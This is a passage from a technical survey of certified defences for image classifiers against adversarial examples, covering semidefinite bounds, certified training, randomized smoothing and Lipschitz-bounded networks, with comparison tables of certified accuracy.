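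As with the linear classifiers discussed earlier, the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Jin and colleagues attacked a digit-classifying network within the radii that a later verifier of this family had computed as safe. When they measured distance with ordinary floating-point software, up to 15% of their attacks changed the prediction within those radii.

### A semidefinite bound

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, instead bounded how fast the margin can fall, as Hein and Andriushchenko had done. The margin falls by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute entries) of its gradient anywhere in the ball. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through which units are on. Raghunathan et al. therefore looked for the largest norm over every combination of on and off units, including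 combinations that no input in the ball produces.

For the two-unit network, let s₁ and s₂, between 0 and 1, stand for how far each unit is on, and let t₁ and t₂, between −1 and 1, stand for the direction in which each input moves. The fastest possible fall is the largest value of

s₁(t₁ − t₂) − s₂(t₁ + t₂),

which is 2. That would give the exact answer, 1 − 2ε. With hundreds of units, however, the problem becomes intractable because it multiplies unknowns by each other. It resembles maximum cut, an NP-hard problem about splitting a network of points into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

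Raghunathan and colleagues adapted Goemans and Williamson's 1995 approximation for maximum cut. They replace each unknown number with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of two numbers with the dot product of the corresponding vectors. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. The bound becomes looser because vectors have more freedom than numbers. If t₁ and t₂ are each 1 or −1, either their sum or their difference is zero, but two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a sum and a difference that are both of length √2. In the example, this raises the bound on the fastest fall from 2 to 1 + √2, about 2.41, so the proved margin at ε = 0.3 is 0.28.

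| Method | Lowest margin | At ε = 0.3 | Largest ε it can certify up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 − 3ε | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Semidefinite bound | 1 − 2.41ε | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| True minimum | 1 − 2ε | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The order of the bounds can change at another input. At (1, 2), with ε below 0.5, the first unit is always off and the second always on, so intervals and the linear relaxation both find the exact minimum of 2 − 2ε. The semidefinite bound still subtracts 2.41ε, because that amount depends only on the network's weights. One solution therefore works for every input, which saves time, but it ignores which units are fixed on or off near a particular input. For the ten digit classes, Raghunathan and colleagues had to solve one program for each of the 45 pairs of classes, and each took about ten minutes.

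Later in the year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, gave a version for ReLU networks of any depth. It expresses z = ReLU(y) as z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0, and relaxes the products in the same way. It gave useful guarantees on three networks that were not trained for it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that this newer certificate is exact for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually not exact for several layers.

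### Training the network to suit the proof

These bounds prove almost nothing about ordinary networks, as Wong and Kolter found when their method certified none of the digits. Certified training includes the bound in the training objective. For each training image, it gives the true class its lowest possible score under the relaxation and every other class its highest, then computes the usual loss from those scores. The whole calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

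In the two-unit example at ε = 0.3, suppose the second class is the true one. In the worst case the intervals allow, its score is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.6. The cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, is then 0.80. This is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, which is 0.51. The loss at the unperturbed input is 0.31.

Raghunathan and colleagues gave a reason, besides the proof itself, to train on an upper bound on the real loss rather than the lower bound that adversarial training uses. Training adjusts the weights to lower the objective. If the objective is a lower bound, it will be lowest partly where the bound is loose, so training drifts towards networks on which the attack search fails. A loose upper bound makes the objective high, so training moves away from networks where the bound is loose.

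Their own comparison shows that a bound can work well on a network trained with it and fail on a network trained with a different bound. They compared two digit classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. They had trained the first on the semidefinite bound, and Wong and Kolter had supplied the second, trained on the linear bound. At ε = 0.1, the semidefinite bound proved that no attack could push the first network's error above 35%, but for the second it could prove only 93%. The linear bound gave 99% for the first network and 26% for the second. Under actual attack, the first network misclassified only 15% of digits and the second 22%. A useless certificate may therefore reflect a mismatch between the network and the proof method, even when the network is fairly robust.

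To make interval training work, Gowal and colleagues average the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss, starting with the ordinary loss alone and moving gradually to equal weights. They also start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, which they found necessary because the boxes around an untrained network's outputs are enormous. By the end of training, the boxes fit well. For their digit network at ε = 0.3, intervals alone proved an error of at most 8.21%, and an exact solver lowered this bound only to 8.05%.

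*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extended the linear method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and tested it on CIFAR-10 images, which Wong and Kolter's first experiments did not include. The table gives results for single networks.

| Images and ℓ∞ size | Training method | Error on unaltered images | Proved upper bound on error |
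|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Raghunathan and colleagues | 4.2% | 35% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 5.82% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Wong and colleagues | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Gowal and colleagues | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| Digits, 0.3 | Wong and colleagues | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| Digits, 0.3 | Gowal and colleagues | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wong and colleagues | 31.72% | 46.11% |
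| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wong and colleagues | 71.33% | 78.22% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 50.51% | 67.96% |

Part of Gowal and colleagues' lead comes from their final check with an exact solver. At ε = 0.1, the solver gave a bound of 2.23%, while intervals alone would have given 2.92%. They also applied an exact solver to a network they had trained with the linear method and got a bound of 3.01%, so most of their advantage over that method remains. The last row of the table comes from their 2019 revision; the 2018 version reported 72.91%.

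Wong and colleagues got a better result at 2/255 than the table shows by using a cascade, a series of networks in which each later one handles the inputs that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade reduced the proved error to 36.4% but made more errors on unaltered images.

The results for digits were good enough to be useful, at least at ε = 0.1. But on CIFAR-10, interval training for ε = 8/255 produced a network that misclassified about half of unaltered images, compared with 16.66% for an ordinary network in the same tests.

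### Why loose boxes train better networks

Intervals did surprisingly well, given that they are the loosest of these relaxations. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) scored each relaxation's tightness by how much it could certify on one fixed, ordinarily trained digit network. Intervals scored 0.73 and Wong and Kolter's relaxation scored 3.00. They then trained the same network design with each relaxation at ε = 0.3. Interval training produced certificates for 86.8% of digits, compared with 69.8% for Wong and Kolter's relaxation. Across six combinations of network and image dataset, a tighter relaxation beat intervals only once, by less than one percentage point.

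A relaxation that is always at least as tight as another certifies everything the other does on any given network, so the best network for it is at least as good. When training with the tighter relaxation gives a worse network, it must be because gradient descent fails to find the best one. Jovanović and colleagues proposed two reasons for this failure.

Some relaxations make the training loss jump. CROWN, a method related to Wong and Kolter's, bounds an undecided ReLU with input y and output z from below by either z ≥ 0 or z ≥ y, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper bounds. For example, a network might have a single input x between −1 and 1, one ReLU with y = x + w, and an output of z + 1, where w is trainable. The network's output can never be below 1. When w is at or just below 0, CROWN uses z ≥ 0 and proves a minimum of 1. When w is just above 0, it switches to z ≥ y,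 and the proved minimum drops to almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop, so a training step can land in a much worse region.

The other reason is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights change in a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear. Wong and Kolter's bounds contain the slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and combine these ratios. The bounds become ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with only two hidden layers of 100 units each. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Wong and Kolter's relaxation has no jumps, so sensitivity is the proposed explanation for its poor result.

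The evidence is stronger for jumps than for sensitivity because Jovanović and colleagues tested jumps separately. They widened the boxes during training, in one version by a constant amount and in others by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed. The versions with jumps were always tighter than the constant one, but at one setting the constant version certified 73.4% of digits and the version with the most frequent jumps only 11.3%, about what a network gets by giving every digit the same answer. With few jumps, the benefit of tighter boxes outweighed the harm from the jumps, and the result was 78.3%. For sensitivity, they offer calculations and plots of the loss, but no similar experiment. Their attempts to repair the tighter relaxations failed to beat intervals, since removing one defect usually introduced another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex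 Relaxations* (2024) later made tight relaxations trainable by smoothing the loss, which supports the view that optimization was the obstacle.

### The distance to ImageNet

For ℓ∞ perturbations, Wong and Kolter's method needs a separate pass for each input entry and one for each undecided unit. A digit image has 784 entries and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, but a 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528. Training would repeat these passes for each image at each step.

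Wong and colleagues removed most of this cost by estimating the sums of absolute weights that the bound requires. They multiply the weights by random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The total is again random, and the median of its absolute value equals the sum of the absolute weights, so a few dozen draws give a fair estimate. The work then grows in proportion to the size of the network instead of its square. (An estimate can be too low, so it is suitable for training, while a final certificate needs the exact sum.)

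Even with this shortcut, the method was slow. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the training digits for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, interval training 3.5 and adversarial training 8.5, while the linear method with 50 random draws took two minutes. They could not run the linear method on their largest network. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that linear relaxations can make training hundreds of times slower and need a lot of memory. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that they still could not scale to ImageNet.

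Intervals took little enough computation that Gowal and colleagues, in their 2019 revision, could train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. But training the network to keep the intervals narrow through so many layers removed most of its ability to tell 1,000 classes apart. It misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 48.84% for a network trained in the ordinary way. For changes of a single brightness level, the proved error was 93.87%.

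## 2018 to 2019: certificates from voting under random noise

All the methods described so far work through a network layer by layer, so either their bounds loosen or their cost grows as the network gets larger. In 2018 researchers found a way to get certificates without looking inside the network. They take any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a second classifier g from it. To classify an input x, they add random noise to many copies of x, run f on each copy and take the most common answer. In symbols,

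g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest,

where every entry of ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The method is randomized smoothing, and g is the smoothed classifier.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and those of a perturbed input x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds largely overlap, so f must give a similar mix of answers on both, however erratic f is. The noise is far larger than the perturbations. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise pattern for a 224 × 224 colour photograph has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the largest radius certified at that noise level in the experiments below is under 2.

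Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences that relied on randomness. The new work also relied on it, but added a calculation of how much noise a given guarantee requires. Three groups published such calculations within about a year, each proving a larger radius than the last for the same classifier g.

### A proof borrowed from privacy

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof. Differential privacy is a standard for answering questions about a database without exposing anyone in it. One adds noise to the answer so that changing a single person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. The paper treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

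Suppose x and x′ are at most a distance L apart. The privacy condition requires, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(output for x is in S) ≤ e^β · P(output for x′ is in S) + γ,

where smaller values of β and γ mean stronger privacy. Privacy researchers already knew that Gaussian noise with σ = (L/β)·√(2 ln(1.25/γ)) meets this condition when β is at most 1.

Let pA be the probability of the most likely class at x, and pB that of the runner-up. The condition implies that at x′ the first class still has probability at least (pA − γ)/e^β, and that no rival has more than e^β·pB + γ. The first class therefore stays ahead if

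pA > e^(2β)·pB + (1 + e^β)·γ.

When pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, choosing β = 1 and γ = 0.04 makes the right-hand side 0.739 + 0.149 = 0.888. This is below 0.9, so the prediction is constant up to L = 0.38σ. The best choice of β and γ raises L only to 0.39σ.

Any computation on a differentially private output is still private, so the noise does not have to go into the image itself. It can go in after the first layer, scaled to that layer's Lipschitz constant, and the rest of the network needs no analysis. Lecuyer and colleagues used this freedom to avoid retraining a large network from scratch. They trained a small noisy network to reproduce its input image, placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing ImageNet classifier, and briefly trained the combination. (They averaged the network's scores over the noise instead of counting votes, but the argument is the same.)

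These were the first certificates for ImageNet. Inception-v3 alone classified 77.5% of the photographs correctly. With noise calibrated for attacks of ℓ2 size 0.1, accuracy fell to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% at a radius of 0.09. A noisier version had a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2, which covers a change of 51 levels in one colour value of one pixel. The radii were small, but the noise lengthened each training step on CIFAR-10 by only about 1.5%.

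*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) returned to privacy theory for its rules on combining noisy steps, which can be used to certify a classifier whose later steps depend on earlier results.

### A larger radius from information theory

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy condition with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence has a parameter a, here greater than 1. Their proof has three steps.

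1. The divergence between the cloud of noisy copies around x and the one around x + δ is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²).
2. Applying a function to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The two mixes of answers from f therefore differ by at most this amount.
3. Changing which class is most likely requires a divergence of at least −ln(1 − pA − pB + 2M), where M is the generalized mean (½(pA^(1−a) + pB^(1−a)))^(1/(1−a)).

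If the divergence in the first step is below the one in the third, the most likely class cannot change. This gives the radius

σ·√(−(2/a)·ln(1 − pA − pB + 2M)),

with a chosen to make it as large as possible. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, a good choice is a = 1.5. Then M is 0.225, the logarithm is −0.80 and the radius is 1.03σ, more than two and a half times what the privacy argument gives.

Li and colleagues also trained the base classifier to give similar outputs on clean and noisy copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.14, they reported a certified accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 53.0% for a single network and 58.7% for a cascade, both by Wong and colleagues. Accuracy on unaltered images was 80.5%, compared with 61.2% for the single network and 68.8% for the cascade. On handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, smoothing had a lower certified accuracy than the cascade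 (69.0% against 74.6%), although it classified far more of the unaltered digits correctly.

### The largest radius the votes can prove

Cohen and colleagues found the best possible radius in 2019. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Their theorem states that g gives the same answer at x + δ as at x whenever ‖δ‖ is below

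R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The guarantee holds for any classifier f, including a network of any size. It also holds when pA is a lower bound on the first class's probability and pB is an upper bound on every other class's probability. This matters because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a large network.

With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5, a pA of at least 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a pA of at least 0.99 gives 1.16.

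The two-class proof asks how badly any base classifier with the observed vote could behave at the perturbed input.

1. At x, the base classifier f returns class A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies. Nothing else about f is known.
2. The smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. One therefore looks for the f that satisfies the first condition and returns A as rarely as possible around x + δ.
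3. Choosing f amounts to choosing the region of inputs it labels A. This region must hold a share pA of the cloud around x, and the worst one holds as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. At each point z, compare the density of the second cloud with that of the first. The worst region consists of the points where this ratio is lowest. If a region left out some of these points and included others with a higher ratio, one could swap them, keeping the share of the first cloud the same and reducing the share of the second.
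4. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio is a constant times exp(δ·z/σ²). It rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not change in any direction at right angles to it. The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
5. Only the part of the noise that points along δ can carry a copy across this boundary, and that part is normal with standard deviation σ. To hold a share pA of the first cloud, the half-space must extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x. Seen from x + δ, the boundary is closer by ‖δ‖, so the half-space holds a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the second cloud.
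6. This share exceeds 1/2 exactly when Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary of the worst half-space lies 0.64 from x. After a perturbation of size 0.3 toward the boundary, even this worst classifier returns A on 75% of the noisy copies, and after one of size 0.64 its vote is evenly split.

The third step is a version of a lemma that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. They found that the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation, given a limit on one kind of error, compares the ratio of the two densities with a cutoff. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe this argument as the standard way to analyze smoothing, though the density ratio becomes too complicated to work with for more elaborate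 kinds of noise.

With more than two classes, the worst case also includes a second half-space, on the far side of x in the direction of δ, where f returns the runner-up. As the input moves, the runner-up's share grows to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two shares equal gives the general formula. Knowing pB separately can give a much larger radius. If pA is 0.7 and no other class has more than 0.1, the radius is 0.90σ, compared with 0.52σ if we assume one other class has the remaining 0.3. The leading class does not need a majority, since the radius is 0.51σ when pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1.

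### What the formula leaves undecided

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius R is tight. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-spaces from the proof give a base classifier that has exactly the observed vote at x but makes the smoothed classifier answer differently at x + δ. Knowing only pA, pB and σ is therefore not enough to certify any point beyond R. Every shorter perturbation is safe, so the certified set is exactly an ℓ2 ball. It is round because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction.

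For a particular network, the true radius can be much larger than R. Consider a base classifier f with a single input that returns class 2 between −0.52 and 0.52 and class 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, adding noise to the input 0 gives a value outside this interval about 60% of the time, and for any other input the share is even higher. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 everywhere, and its true radius is infinite. The theorem gives only 0.25 at the input 0, because a different base classifier could produce the same 60% vote and have a boundary 0.25 away. Proving a larger radius would require examining f itself.

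For a two-class linear classifier, the formula is exact and smoothing does not change the classifier. The linear classifier in the earlier example had a score of 20 and weights of length 5, so the boundary was 4 away. If σ is 4, the noise adds a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 20 to the score, so the predicted class stays the same with probability Φ(1), about 84%. The theorem then gives a radius of 4 × 1 = 4. If σ is 2, the probability is Φ(2), about 98%, and the radius is 2 × 2, which is again 4.

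### A Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the network

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues derived the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. Let p_c(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to class c. They proved that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is. A perturbation δ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most ‖δ‖/σ each, so the gap between them cannot close until ‖δ‖ reaches R.

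This is the margin rule again, with a constant that one chooses instead of calculating. For AlexNet or any other network smoothed with σ = 0.5, the constant is 2 when the votes are measured on the Φ⁻¹ scale, compared with about 790,000 from AlexNet's layer bounds.

Rescaling by Φ⁻¹ gives a larger radius. The raw share p_c(x) is also Lipschitz, with constant 0.80/σ, but for pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1 it gives a radius of only 0.50σ, compared with 1.28σ after rescaling. Without rescaling, even a unanimous vote would give at most 0.63σ. Both Lipschitz bounds hold for any function with values between 0 and 1, which later allowed researchers to smooth an agent's estimates of future reward.

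### Counting votes

Nobody can compute the exact vote of a large network, so g has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues wrote one procedure for predicting and another for certifying.

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then calculates the probability of a lead at least this large if the two classes were equally likely. If that probability is at most a chosen limit α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class when the vote is 67 to 33 but abstains when it is 66 to 34. The chance that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

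CERTIFY has four steps.

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and guess that the most common answer is the top class.
2. Run f on a large number of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how many receive that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

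The second step uses fresh copies because the class with the most votes in one sample often got there partly by chance, so a bound computed from the same sample could be too high. The last step assigns all the remaining probability to one other class, which makes the radius smaller than necessary when several classes share that probability. Cohen and colleagues found that a single runner-up usually takes most of the remaining votes, so the reduction is modest.

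The number of copies limits the certified radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99% of the copies receive the same class. If pA were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.16. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the certified radius is about 1.15, but with 100 copies it is only 0.67.

The number of samples limits the certified radius, even when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), which is only 0.99993 for 100,000 copies. The certified radius then cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. This limit grows very slowly with n, from about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies to 4.3σ with a million.

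The theorem guarantees that g(x + δ) equals g(x) within the certified radius, but the vote at x + δ may still be almost even. An attacker who finds such a point can make PREDICT abstain most of the time, because a limited sample cannot establish which class is ahead. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on photographs that g classified wrongly, so they reduced accuracy only slightly.

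### The ImageNet experiment

Training only on clean images does not prepare a network to classify the noisy copies used in voting. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy was close to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ as in voting, and otherwise trained as usual. A different amount of noise in training lowered certified accuracy, and too little seemed to do more harm than too much.

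Their base classifiers for ImageNet were standard 50-layer residual networks, one for each of three noise levels. They certified every hundredth photograph in the validation set, 500 in all, with α = 0.001. Certifying each photograph took 110 seconds, mostly to run the network 100,000 times, so the full set of 50,000 would have taken about 64 days. The table shows certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

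| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The best certified accuracies at radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 are 49%, 37%, 19% and 12%, but no single classifier achieves all four. Someone who wants certificates at radius 2 has to accept 44% accuracy on unaltered photographs. (A summary table by Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 beside the 19%, but their detailed results show it comes from σ = 1.) The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the certified radius to 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

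The 49% is based on only 500 photographs, so it has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for possible false certificates, which lowers the 49% by about one point.

These figures were far better than earlier ImageNet results. Lecuyer and colleagues had certified 40% at a radius of 0.2, while the new classifier reached 49% at 0.5. Interval training had given a proven accuracy of only about 6% against changes of one brightness level to every value, on photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. For a full 224 × 224 photograph, all such changes fit inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.52, where smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies somewhat under 29%. The comparison is rough because the image sizes differ and the interval bounds, unlike those from smoothing, do not depend on sampling.

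On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three networks that Wong and colleagues had trained for ℓ2 perturbations. A smoothed network of the same small design had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, and a larger base network did better at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attributed the smaller network's advantage to the side effects of training for a relaxation, which can drive many of a network's weights to zero. A base classifier for smoothing doesn't have this constraint and can use its full capacity to recognize noisy images.

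Higher resolution also allows a larger certified radius. Suppose one doubles the width and height of an image and averages each block of four noisy pixels before classifying. Averaging halves the noise, so one can use twice the σ on the larger image and get the same votes, which doubles the certified radius. This partly answers the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius means less for an image with more pixels.

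### The base network remains vulnerable

The certificate applies only to g, not to f. In the single-input example, f returns class 2 at 0 while g returns class 1, and moving the input from 0.5 to 0.55 changes f's answer but not g's. A deep network can have many such pockets around ordinary photographs. Smoothing does not remove them, but they affect the vote little if few noisy copies fall into them.

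Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to hold the vote each time they use the classifier, because running f alone saves time but has no guarantee. Prediction needs far fewer copies than certification. With 100 copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and was right on 65% of them at σ = 0.25. The proof also assumes that the attacker fixes δ before the noise is drawn. For a single image, fresh noise on every query satisfies this assumption, but it fails when an attacker can watch an agent's earlier steps and adapt.

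## 2019 to 2026: how far classifier certificates have come and what they leave out

The smoothing theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier, so a base classifier that recognizes noisy images better gives larger certificates without a new proof. Most of the progress in smoothing since 2019 has come from better base classifiers.

### Better base classifiers

Cohen and colleagues had trained their base classifier on noisy copies of clean images. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier and trained their base classifier on noisy copies of the attacked images. The smoothed classifier predicts by vote, and a tiny change to an image usually changes no votes, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Salman and colleagues therefore averaged the network's class probabilities over a few noisy copies and searched for the perturbation that made the average for the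 true class lowest. The guarantee still comes from the theorem, but with this adversarial training, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 12% to 20% at a radius of 3.

The next large gain came from removing the noise before classifying. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise of any strength. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) that smoothing adds this kind of noise. Their base classifier uses a ready-made diffusion model to clean each noisy copy in a single step and a ready-made ordinary classifier to label the result. The noisy copy only needs to be rescaled first. Diffusion models expect a picture of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·(standard noise), so one picks a such that (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiplies the noisy copy by √a.

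Athalye and colleagues had broken several defences that cleaned up images before classifying them. The same attack does not threaten this design, because its guarantee comes from the vote over noisy copies. If the cleaning step fails on some copies, the leading class gets fewer votes and the certified radius shrinks.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested such a pipeline on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy was 64.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 46% and 37% for Cohen and colleagues' network at the same noise level. The pipeline is much larger, with 552 million weights in the diffusion model and 305 million in the classifier. Results also vary between implementations. Zargarbashi and colleagues used the same design, noise level and number of samples but measured only 51.6% at a radius of 0.5.

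### A noise level for each image

Cohen and colleagues found that no single noise level σ is best at every radius. The best level also differs a lot from image to image. But choosing σ separately for each image invalidates the proof, which compares two noise distributions of equal width, because an attacker's change to the image could also change σ.

Sun and colleagues prove that a certificate holds if σ stays constant near the image x. Suppose the rule for choosing σ gives the same value everywhere within a distance R₁ of x, and the usual formula with that σ gives a radius R₂. The prediction is then constant within the smaller of R₁ and R₂. They also checked their proofs with Lean, a computer proof checker.

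The method also uses smoothing to certify that the choice of σ is constant around x. One smoothed classifier, whose classes are the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1, chooses σ for the image, and a second labels the image using that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so if the choice of σ is certified to 0.9 and the label to 1.2, the final radius is 0.9. Each step may fail with probability α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α.

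To train the first classifier, they estimate the certified radius of every training image at each noise level from 100 noisy copies. Choosing the wrong noise level reduces the radius by only 0.1 for an image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but from 1.6 to 0 for one with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0. They therefore give each noise level a weight in the training labels that grows with its radius, so that mistakes that lose more radius count for more.

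The dual system's benefit is modest. On CIFAR-10, it had a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2, better than a fixed σ of 1 at both (32.2% and 4.9%). But a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at radius 0.5 (49.5%) and was still ahead at 1.25 (19.5% against 17.8%), even though only the dual system had received extra training. The classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 fell behind only at larger radii, where it has no certificates. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where the fixed σ of 0.5 is ahead up to a radius of 1.5. The dual system suits someone who needs one classifier for a wide range of radii and can accept about 60% more computation per image.

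### Where certified accuracy stands

The main alternative to smoothing for ℓ2 balls is the margin rule, applied to networks with a small known Lipschitz constant. Most networks built for this purpose had at most 32 million weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained one with two billion. All its weight matrices are orthogonal, an idea that goes back to Parseval networks. An ordinary gradient step would make them non-orthogonal, so training multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead.

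Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution of a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly also reversing the sign of every value. Their network therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing.

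Enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million weights raised its accuracy on unaltered versions of the small CIFAR-10 images, but lowered its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The larger network was overfitting, and adding training images from a diffusion model fixed this. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

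For ℓ∞ balls, certified training remains the standard approach. Newer versions blend the loss found by an attack, which underestimates the worst case, with the loss from interval bounds, which overestimates it, so the blend can be closer to the true worst case than either. The certified-training figures below are for one such blend and come from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2024). The smoothing figures are Sun and colleagues' measurements of diffusion denoising with fixed noise, and the Lipschitz figures come from Hu and colleagues.

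| Images | Norm and radius | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz-bounded network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Lipschitz-bounded network | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Certified training | 80% | 63% |
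| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certified training | 53% | 35% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz-bounded network | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Lipschitz-bounded network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
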